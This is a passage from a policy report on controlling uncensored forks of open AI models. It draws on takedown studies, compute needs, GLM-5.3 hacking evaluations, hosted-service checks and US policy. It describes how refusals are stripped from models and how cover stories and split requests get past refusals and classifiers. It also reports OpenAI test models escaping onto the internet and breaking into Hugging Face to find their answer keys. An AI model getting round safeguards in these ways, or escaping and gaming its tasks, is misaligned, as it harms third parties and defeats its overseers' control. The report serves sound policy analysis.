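$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unaffected}} = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

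visits a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the block, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier months.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, and anyone could get round them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

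Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three waves with data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people over seven months, but for the two earlier waves the company supplied only averages for ten groups of users. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

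Blocking The Pirate Bay cut visits to it by at least 80 per cent, but its users visited other torrent sites and VPN services more often, and their use of paid streaming showed no lasting increase. After later blocks, users of the blocked sites visited paid services more than they otherwise would have, by about 8 per cent in 2013 and 7 to 12 per cent in 2014. Use of unblocked piracy sites also fell in 2014, but it was already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the blocks, so the researchers do not quantify the blocks' effect on it.

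The percentage increases reflect a small change in behaviour. Affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to paid services after the 2014 blocks, so the increase was about one extra visit every four to six months. The data end three months after each wave of blocks, and Danaher and colleagues accept that the effect may have faded as people found new sites. Their research programme receives unrestricted gifts from the film industry's trade association, which they say had no control over the work.

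Their explanation is that finding a new site takes effort. Someone who loses one piracy site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find a replacement, learn to use it and risk malware. They think fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced torrent use in 2013 too, and they found no such fall.

Lawful alternatives also improved between the waves. Netflix had opened in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was still new. Blocking a single site might therefore have worked better in 2014 than in 2012. The study cannot fully separate the effect of blocking more sites from that of the growing appeal of paid services, although a Dutch study it cites also found no lasting fall in piracy after internet providers there blocked The Pirate Bay.

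### Closing a site that holds the files

On 19 January 2012, the American government seized the servers of Megaupload, a file-storage site holding 25 petabytes of data, much of it pirated. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) obtained weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals from three major studios in 12 countries. In the month before the seizure, 17 per cent of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States. If the closure turned some pirates into customers, sales should have risen most in countries where the sites were widely used, such as Spain.

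They did, and Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. The same test on the following winter found no such pattern, so the rise was probably not seasonal. But 12 countries is a small sample, and four of them (France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico) account for much of the pattern. The study measured revenue, not piracy. The extra sales were few compared with the number of people who lost access to Megaupload, and most of those people may have carried on pirating elsewhere.

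The closure of kino.to, a German site for watching pirated films, had less effect. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert found a significant but short-lived fall in piracy in *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*. New sites soon appeared and the market split among more of them, which may have made future enforcement harder. The published version, *Catch Me If You Can*, compares 20,000 consumers in Germany and three other countries and reports little increase in lawful viewing.

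Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Megaupload stored the films, whereas kino.to only linked to films stored elsewhere. Deleting a fork from Hugging Face resembles closing Megaupload because it removes the file itself. However, replacing 25 petabytes of films takes an enormous amount of uploading, while somebody with a copy of the 4-gigabyte uncensored Plover could upload it again in about half an hour on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

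Two other results in Danaher and colleagues' review suggest that enforcement has to continue. E-book sales rose 15 per cent when a company kept finding pirated copies and having websites and search engines remove them. In Sweden, a tougher copyright law raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to normal after enforcement slackened.

### Drug markets

In November 2014, in Operation Onymous, police from Europe and the United States seized three of the largest online drug markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, tracked those three and two large markets that stayed open, Agora and Evolution, from 41 weeks before the operation to 21 weeks after it. They used customer reviews as a proxy for sales, since buyers usually leave one.

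Sales fell for about nine weeks after the police operation, even on markets the police had not touched, then recovered and passed their earlier level. Prices barely changed, although a serious shortage should have raised them. The markets had been growing before the operation, and the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much higher sales would have been without the operation. The data were also too patchy for formal statistical tests.

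Dealers seem to have been more cautious than buyers. Of those who had sold only on the seized markets, 8 per cent were selling on Agora or Evolution under a recognisable name 12 weeks later. The others may have stopped, moved to smaller markets or returned under new names.

In July 2017, as part of Operation Bayonet, the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest darknet market, without announcing it. Many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, collecting users' messages and addresses, then closed it and announced the operation.

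van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, traced the 220 sellers who joined another market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half came from AlphaBay, 2 per cent from Hansa and 8 per cent from both, and 40 per cent had no history that a specialist search engine could find. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 per cent, but its chart and its count of 131 migrants imply about half.) Two-thirds of the traceable sellers had kept both their name and their encryption key. After Hansa closed, the number of arrivals from Hansa levelled off and the number with no history rose.

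The researchers infer that many Hansa sellers abandoned their identities and so lost the reputations that brought in customers. Chua (2021) also found that the news that police had impersonated Hansa's operators eroded trust on Dream Market, whereas the ordinary takedown of AlphaBay did not.

Some of the sellers without a history may really have been new, though. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would have turned up on Dream Market anyway. The study ends weeks after the operation and does not measure sales, so it is better evidence of concealment than of a fall in drug dealing.

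### Sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for about $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers trying to disconnect opponents from online games.

Police have tried many ways of stopping booters, and the table combines results from two studies of their effects. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used five years of attack records from decoy machines and the totals that booters publish about themselves. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week based on the trend and the season, then looked for falls after each police action. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined two later waves of takedowns using similar attack data, web traffic and messages between users. The figure for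 arrests comes from Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of *Booting the Booters*.

| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing of booter operators | No consistent effect | – |
| Arrests | Fell | About 2 weeks |
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | Fell worldwide | 13 weeks |
| Search adverts warning British users, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on British targets stopped rising | About 6 months |
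| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Fell by a third | At least 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | Fell by 20 to 40 per cent | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Little or none | – |

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) separately measured the effects of the 2018 seizures, using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

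The 2022 operation is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that hitting many outlets at once has a lasting effect. It took half of all working booters offline, and police also set up fake ones that warned anybody who registered. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, and attacks recovered within about six weeks. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the research group blog Light Blue Touchpaper, two major booters survived both waves and carried on at a steady rate.

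The sites that came back had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered. Counting only those visits would therefore have greatly overstated the operation's success.

The warning adverts look like good value at a few thousand pounds. Attacks on other countries kept rising while those on Britain levelled off, which makes it more likely that the adverts were responsible. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, so some may have learned from the adverts that it is not.

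### Communities banned from Reddit

Reddit, a site of user-run forums, banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown in 2015 for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared those forums' members with similar Reddit users, using more than 100 million posts and comments. More members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech in the following months, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

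The researchers identified hate speech by words typical of the banned forums. People may use fewer insults about weight when they no longer have a forum for them, even if their views haven't changed. The researchers also measured only speech on Reddit, and some members had moved to rival sites.

A later study, *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker effect from a much larger ban, Reddit's closure of about 2,000 forums in 2020. Of the affected users, 15.6 per cent left, and the rest became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average. But about 5 per cent of users became far more toxic. The study used a general measure of toxicity, so the 6.6 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 80 per cent.

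In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. One, r/The_Donald, was for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other, r/Incels, was for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving. Members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, but the researchers did not find the same overall change among members of r/Incels.

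A smaller community can still do more harm if its remaining members become dangerous enough, and neither study measured offline violence or harassment. The loss of newcomers is the more useful finding for model files, because the archives and message boards that share deleted models are probably just as hard for newcomers to find.

### Outlets and substitutes

Takedowns seem to work best when they close many outlets at once, but the booters show that this is not enough if the outlets can easily reopen. A joint removal of uncensored models by Hugging Face, ModelScope and Ollama would partly resemble the 2014 piracy blocks, because most casual users would not know where else to look. Civitai's ban was more like the Pirate Bay block, since the files could move straight to another large site. Even after a joint removal, forks would be easy to replace, because reposting one takes only a copy and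 a free account, while a booter needs working servers.

Piracy also had a convenient lawful substitute, since people who gave up on a blocked site could watch many of the same films on Netflix. Drug buyers and people who wanted to attack websites had no lawful equivalent, and both markets recovered within a few months. The comparison is rough because the fields differ in many other ways.

Whether a fork has a substitute depends on what its user wants. Someone who downloaded the uncensored Plover to summarise criminal cases might manage with an ordinary model that refuses less often, but someone who wants fake nudes of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Removal may therefore divert harmless users more easily than harmful ones, and a fall in total downloads would not show which group had left.

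Police also had some success in undermining trust, but that depends partly on users having something to fear. A drug dealer who learns that police ran his market may face prison, whereas downloading an uncensored language model is usually legal. News that police had run a popular repackager's account would therefore probably annoy its users more than frighten them. Warnings or decoys make more sense for tools that are plainly illegal, such as generators of child sexual abuse images in a country that bans them. Even there, a user who already has the file can stop visiting the sites where police might be watching.

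### Files that people download once

The biggest difference is that most of these markets depend on repeat visits. Customers need a working booter for every attack, and drug users have to buy again when they run out, but someone who has downloaded Plover can use it for years without visiting a site again.

Suppose that 10,000 people already have the uncensored Plover and another 1,000 download it each month. A takedown reduces new downloads by 30 per cent for six weeks, roughly what police achieved against booters in 2022. At the end of that period, 11,050 people have the model instead of 11,500, about 4 per cent fewer. If the other 450 download it once copies reappear, the difference disappears. The same percentage cut to a service, rather than to downloads, would have reduced everyone's use by 30 per cent for six weeks.

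Timing therefore matters more for a model than for a booter. If a host removes a fork on its first day, when only 50 people have it, a six-week fall in downloads affects most of its potential users. But enthusiasts are the most likely to have it by then, and also the most likely to repost it.

Models go out of date, so users have some reason to return. People who run models at home often want an uncensored version of the latest one, much as film pirates want new releases. The thousands of discussions on mradermacher's request page suggest that this demand is substantial. A host that kept removing new forks promptly, as the e-book company did with pirated books, might leave casual users with older and weaker models. The removals would have to delay access for a long time compared with the time between releases, which is hard when tools like Heretic work so quickly.

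## Enforcement through computing power and hosted services

Someone who has downloaded a fork still needs a computer that can run it. A laptop is enough for a small model, but the largest open models need equipment that most people would have to rent. The companies that rent it out can check who their customers are and refuse some of them, as hosted services can.

### How much memory a model needs

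To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The amount depends on how many weights there are and how many bits each one takes:

$$\text{gigabytes} = \text{billions of weights} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

At 4 bits per weight, the uncensored Plover needs 4 gigabytes. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it needs about 377 gigabytes. Data centres run such models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. A common kind has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five of them could hold GLM-5.3 with 23 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and this can easily exceed 23 gigabytes if the text is long or there are many users.

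| Model | Billions of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | 8 | 16 GB | 4 GB | A decent laptop |
| The model Venice.ai commissioned | 24 | 48 GB | 12 GB | A good gaming computer |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 640 GB | 160 GB | Three 80 GB accelerators |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | At least five 80 GB accelerators |

GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different weights.

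Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* puts the rent for eight large accelerators at about $30 an hour. Generating 100 million tokens at 100 tokens a second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, which the article suggests may be the biggest obstacle for criminals. But such machines normally handle many requests at once, which makes each token far cheaper. Renting them for eight hours would cost about $240, a small sum for someone planning to extort a company.

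A few individuals could avoid renting. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and GLM-5.3 would fit on it at 4 bits. The computer would be slow at long jobs, but its owner would not need anyone's permission to run the model.

Only governments, companies, well-funded criminals and a few rich hobbyists can therefore run a fork of GLM-5.3 on their own machines. Everyone else has to rent a machine or pay a hosted service, which usually leaves a payment record.

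This limit already misses many forks. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of uncensored repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small enough to run on laptops. The limit also weakens as developers fit more ability into smaller models. If the size needed for a given skill halved every year, a model with 8 billion weights would match today's GLM-5.3 at that skill in about six and a half years. If the size halved every six months, it would take a little over three years. Nobody knows the rate for hacking skills, but controls on computing seem more likely to delay private use of a given ability than to prevent it.

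### The GLM-5.3 evaluations

GLM-5.3 matters here because it is too large to run on most home computers and unusually good at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published tests of it on 17 September 2026. The American AI company Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

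Both measured how well the model develops exploits (working attacks on software flaws). The table gives their results, using the CAISI figures reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% for the best US model |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% for the best US model |
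| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Binary Exploitation | Anthropic | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 for Claude Mythos Preview |

GLM-5.3 looks far behind in CAISI's results and nearly level in Anthropic's, partly because the two scored it differently, with CAISI taking the best of three attempts at each task. They also compared it with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models, so it should roughly match Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap somewhat wider, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

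The original model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, while the version that Anthropic modified refused between 2 and 12 per cent, depending on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the modified version's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Vonk puts the cost of the modification at about $4,400, or $1,200 for an experienced team. Most users would not have to pay this, because several developers published modified versions within days of the model's release.

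But the unmodified GLM-5.3 was also fairly easy to misuse. It went along with a simulated attack 64 per cent of the time when the tester gave it a false cover story, compared with 100 per cent for the modified version. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in another test, by the security company Irregular, the unmodified model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three. Suppressing every modified copy would therefore still leave attackers with much of the help they wanted, as long as the original stayed available.

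Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. It also uses the report to ask governments to test the model's successors. The results on hacking ability are still credible, because CAISI and Irregular each called GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model they had tested. Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable, because Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks for safety tests and hardening, although Anthropic's results suggest that this achieved little.

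Anthropic also reports that the same techniques failed against Claude, its own family of models. Claude's customers cannot use two of the three techniques, because they cannot alter the model's weights or write part of its reasoning. The comparison therefore reflects who controls the computers running each model as much as how well each company trained it. A company hosting GLM-5.3 could also block those two techniques.

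### Companies that host uncensored models

Some hosts sell access to models whose refusals have been removed. Abliteration.ai, for example, lets customers use a modified GLM-5.3 through a browser or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. SC Media reported that the company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. The company said it was working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

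Its co-founder, Devon, says that defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, predicts that people will use such models for harm. Some security companies find the models useful for simulating attacks on their clients, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary models themselves.

Venice.ai sells a wider range of models, and 10a Labs counted 144 in its catalogue, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its general uncensored model cost $0.20 per million tokens (about 750,000 words) of input, and an uncensored role-play model cost $0.50. The model Venice commissioned from Dolphin's creator reportedly refuses 2.2 per cent of requests. Seventy-seven GitHub projects use that model or Venice's API, and at least one is a copy of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. When Venice launched in 2024, it let people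 try the service without an account and promised not to store conversations on its servers.

If Venice were shut down, many users of the model it commissioned could run it at home, because anyone can download it and it fits on a gaming computer. Few people who use GLM-5.3 through Abliteration.ai could run it themselves if that company closed, and most would need another host.

The operator of a hosted service also has powers that the developer of an open model gives up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses appear, controlling access, and withdrawing the model. Abliteration.ai could do all four with the copies on its own machines.

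### Checks on customers and their requests

A hosted service chooses the model and receives every request, so it knows more about what is being run than a cloud company that rents out machines. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many accelerators they use and for how long. It doesn't normally look at what customers run, and a bank or hospital would object if it did. It could search for files that match the hashes of known forks, but it would miss any that a customer had encrypted.

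Companies that rent out computing power and companies that host models can both check their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the rule had not taken effect when the Biden administration ended a year later. A check gives the police a name and deters people who would misuse a model only anonymously. But it also connects that name to whatever the customer asks about, which may include an illness or a legal problem. Criminals can get around checks by using stolen documents or a shell company, or by buying access from someone who has already passed. Legitimate companies also routinely resell access. Someone who uses a chatbot built on Venice's API is the chatbot maker's customer, so Venice may never learn who they are.

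A misuse classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Because it runs on the host's machines, customers cannot remove it by fine-tuning, and the host can improve it for everyone at once. A host could also use one with an uncensored model, blocking requests about nerve agents and child sexual abuse while letting the model help a security tester whom other models would refuse.

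Hacking requests are harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. The cover story that worked on GLM-5.3 might also get past a classifier, unless the host has checked who is asking. An attacker can also split a job into parts that look harmless and send them to different hosts. Classifiers have a privacy advantage, since software can read a request without storing it.

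Logging makes it easier to catch jobs that a customer has divided into separate requests, because the host can examine the requests together. It also preserves evidence for the police. But stored requests are valuable to thieves. In September 2024, hackers took 1.9 million email addresses and users' prompts from Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that ran renamed Dolphin models. Some of the prompts described child sexual abuse, which investigators would want to know about, but the theft also exposed people's lawful fantasies and left them open to blackmail.

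A host could limit the damage by keeping only the requests that its classifier flags and deleting those after a month. It would then lose the harmless-looking requests in a job split into parts, which were the best reason for keeping logs. Some legitimate customers, such as a company investigating a break-in, would avoid any service that keeps logs.

Lawmakers could instead make hosts liable for harm they should have foreseen and let them choose their own precautions, which would avoid writing one company's current methods into law. A host that had verified its customers and blocked the worst requests might have a defence, similar to the "all reasonable steps" defence in Britain's ban on undressing tools. But a victim would have to prove that the model's answer contributed to the harm, which is difficult if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. American courts also have not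 settled whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text generated by a model.

Liability could also reduce users' privacy, because a host worried about being sued would probably collect more information about them. It would probably also refuse more lawful requests. A small company with few assets might do neither, since it could not pay a large judgment anyway.

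These controls are weak against providers in countries that don't require them. Many hosts accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can often switch by changing an address and a password. A government could block a foreign host's website or press card companies to drop it, as Civitai's processor dropped Civitai. That would deter some casual users, but determined customers could use a VPN and pay in cryptocurrency. Switching to foreign hosts could also leave honest customers with less careful providers, as Dean Ball warned about Chinese models.

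### The US rule on remote access to chips

The United States has some power over foreign data centres because many of them depend on American chips. Its export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

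The rule is a useful precedent because it regulates the use of chips over the internet as well as their shipment. To comply, a data centre must know who its large customers are. Regulators could in principle use the same approach to make a foreign data centre's chip licence conditional on checking all its customers or refusing to host certain services.

The rule, though, depends on who receives the computing power and how much they get, whatever model they run. To enforce a ban on forks, a cloud company would need to know which model a customer runs, which it usually can't see. Eight accelerators rented for an afternoon would also be hard to notice among a large data centre's ordinary business. Data centres that use Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, would have less reason to cooperate.

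The chip rule may affect forks more by slowing the release of new models to modify. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. Most uncensored models of Chinese origin derive from Alibaba's Qwen, so the effect on forks would depend largely on whether Alibaba faced a similar delay. Fork producers could also switch to open models from other countries.

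## Tolerating modified models under conditions

A developer, host or government that leaves a fork available can still influence what happens to it. The developer can overlook breaches of its licence as long as people credit the original model. A host can label forks and require people to identify themselves before downloading them, and a registry can ask the makers of forks to disclose what they changed. The law can protect people who modify models to study their dangers.

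### Developers who know and do not act

Copyright owners often know about infringement and leave it alone. *Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008) describes this as an "opt-in" system, in which a use goes ahead unless the owner objects. Wu's example in Slate's *Tolerated Use* is the Leaky Cauldron, a Harry Potter fan site full of unlicensed characters and fan art. Its operators knew that J.K. Rowling and her film studio could shut it down, but suing teenage fans would have been poor marketing.

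Something similar happened in January 2024, when somebody posted Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. Instead of demanding a takedown, he commented that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the file.

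This did Mistral little harm, since the model was old. Outsiders got a copy they could study openly, and Mensch confirmed that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. But his joke left the terms of use unclear. In the Hugging Face thread under his comment, *Might consider attribution*, somebody proposed calling the terms "apache-2.0-but-leaked", and a business reading the thread could not have known whether Mistral would object to commercial use.

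A developer can exploit that uncertainty. It might ignore a small company's fork for two years, then demand payment once the company becomes a competitor. Wu's remedy is a "no action policy", in which the owner announces in advance what it will not pursue. Plover's developer could promise to leave translations and compressed copies alone if they name Plover, and reserve the right to act against forks made for fraud.

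A developer can forgive a breach of its licence, but it cannot forgive harm to other people on their behalf, such as when somebody uses a fork to make fake nudes of a classmate.

### Labels and gates

A host can keep the uncensored Plover online but mark it as uncensored, leave it out of recommendations, and make people log in and accept terms before they download it. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from deliberate misuse. A label could stop a shop owner from unknowingly putting an uncensored model into a customer chatbot, but it won't deter a fraudster, who may be searching for that label.

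The host also learns which accounts downloaded the file. With such a list, Hugging Face could have warned the people affected when a researcher found malware in five uncensored models in November 2026.

People can get past a gate with a false name, or wait for somebody else to share the file. Suppose each person who downloads the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting it somewhere without a gate. After 1,000 downloads, the chance that at least one of them has done so is

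$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The gate would still work on everyone who didn't know about the other copy. A worse problem is that gates collect personal information. On Hugging Face, the uploader of a gated model receives the username and email address of everyone who requests access. A criminal could gate an uncensored model to build a list of people who want one, then send them malware or blackmail them.

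### Registration with ancestry and test results

A registry would record each fork's parent, what its maker changed, and how the fork performed on agreed tests. Makers would file the entries, and a host, an industry body or a government agency would check at least some of them. If somebody discovered that a model tends to write insecure code, the registry's operator could find the model's descendants and alert their makers.

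The registry could check a model's declared parent by comparing the two models' weights. It could also store the hash of the file that the maker tested, so that nobody could test a mild version and release a different one. But each repackaged copy would have a different hash and need its own entry, so a prolific repackager such as mradermacher would have to automate its filings. Many people who publish a single uncensored model probably wouldn't bother to file.

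Makers could lie about their training data or train a fork to do well on the tests. Publishing the results could also help attackers, who could look up which fork is best at hacking. Keeping the scores private would avoid that, but then other researchers couldn't check them.

Honest makers also have reason to fear registration, because a later government that decided to suppress uncensored models could use the registry to identify forks and the people responsible for them. Anyone who had uploaded under a false name and skipped registration would be safer. Makers therefore need some assurance that registering won't count against them, or the registry will mostly list harmless models.

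### Legal protection for safety research

Safety researchers often have to do what a licence or a site's rules forbid. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals so it could measure what attackers could do with the model, and AI Forensics asked image models to undress a person who did not exist. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish such work if the researcher meets certain conditions.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Account suspensions matter less for open models because researchers can keep their own copies. Researchers who study these models have more reason to worry about prosecution, or about a host deleting the forks they are studying. A host could help by keeping removed forks in a private archive for researchers.

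Authorities can decide who gets protection in two main ways. They can approve named organisations in advance, as Britain's new law on child sexual abuse image-generators allows, or they can judge a researcher's conduct afterwards. The US Justice Department took the second approach in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith computer security research.

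Requiring approval in advance keeps out most impostors, but whoever controls the list of approved researchers can exclude critics. Judging researchers by their conduct instead is fairer to independent ones but easier to abuse, since anyone can write "for research only" on a model's page. Reasonable conditions might include keeping the fork on a secure machine and reporting serious findings to the developer. Publishing a finished tool like Heretic is harder to judge, because researchers and criminals would both use it.

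Without such research, outsiders would know very little about forks. Most figures on what uncensored models will answer come from people who downloaded and tried the models.

### The US decision to monitor

The United States considered restricting open models in 2024 and decided to wait. The government had asked its telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), for advice on powerful models with published weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a part of NTIA's report, sets out three options: restrict such models, monitor them, or accept and perhaps promote them.

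NTIA thought restriction might keep dangerous tools from attackers, but would slow safety research and could push investment and talent abroad. Monitoring would let the government aim its response at specific risks, though it would cost money and require companies to hand over information. Doing nothing would burden developers least, but would leave the government poorly informed about new dangers.

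On 30 July, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, but no restrictions on the open models then available. Its *Open Model Weights Report* found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches Recommendations* advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, act on the results, and keep the option to restrict some models later.

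That was a sensible reading of limited evidence, but the option to restrict later is less useful for open models than it sounds. The government could block the next release, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Monitoring therefore has to detect a danger before a model is published, or at least predict it from earlier models.

The government has since followed the advice against restrictions more closely than the advice to monitor. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing the most advanced models. On 4 August the White House told American companies that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open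 and closed models.

The exemption still allowed some monitoring. Six weeks later, the government's testers at CAISI published their results on GLM-5.3, but by then anyone, including attackers, could download its weights.

A bill in Congress, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. By contrast, a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan.

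### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known example of a legitimate need for open models comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agent collected passwords and spread to other internal systems over a weekend (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The agent left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face staff tried to analyse them with leading hosted models, which required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the company.

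Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones readily handle.

A day after that article appeared, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems, with their refusals reduced for the test. The models found an unknown software flaw, used it to escape onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the problems.

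Models with reduced refusals had caused the emergency, which complicates Sacks's argument. Hugging Face had already said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model ready to run privately before an attack.

The incident is also weaker evidence for uncensored forks than for open models in general. Hugging Face used Z.ai's original GLM-5.2, so deleting every uncensored fork would have made no difference. A smaller company might have struggled to respond the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the model has about 753 billion weights, the same as GLM-5.3, which needs at least five large accelerators.

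Vetted access to a hosted model is another possible solution. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more help with security work. But the approval came after the break-in, and using the hosted model would have meant sending the stolen passwords to OpenAI, whose models had taken them.

### Who should have unrestricted models

Philipp Weidmann, who created Heretic, a tool that removes refusals from AI models, defends it on political grounds. In a report by the American broadcaster NPR, he said that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable for AI to say, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He compares AI to a search engine and accepts that criminals will use it, as they use other tools. He is also working to keep Heretic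 available in case sites such as Hugging Face delete the models people make with it.

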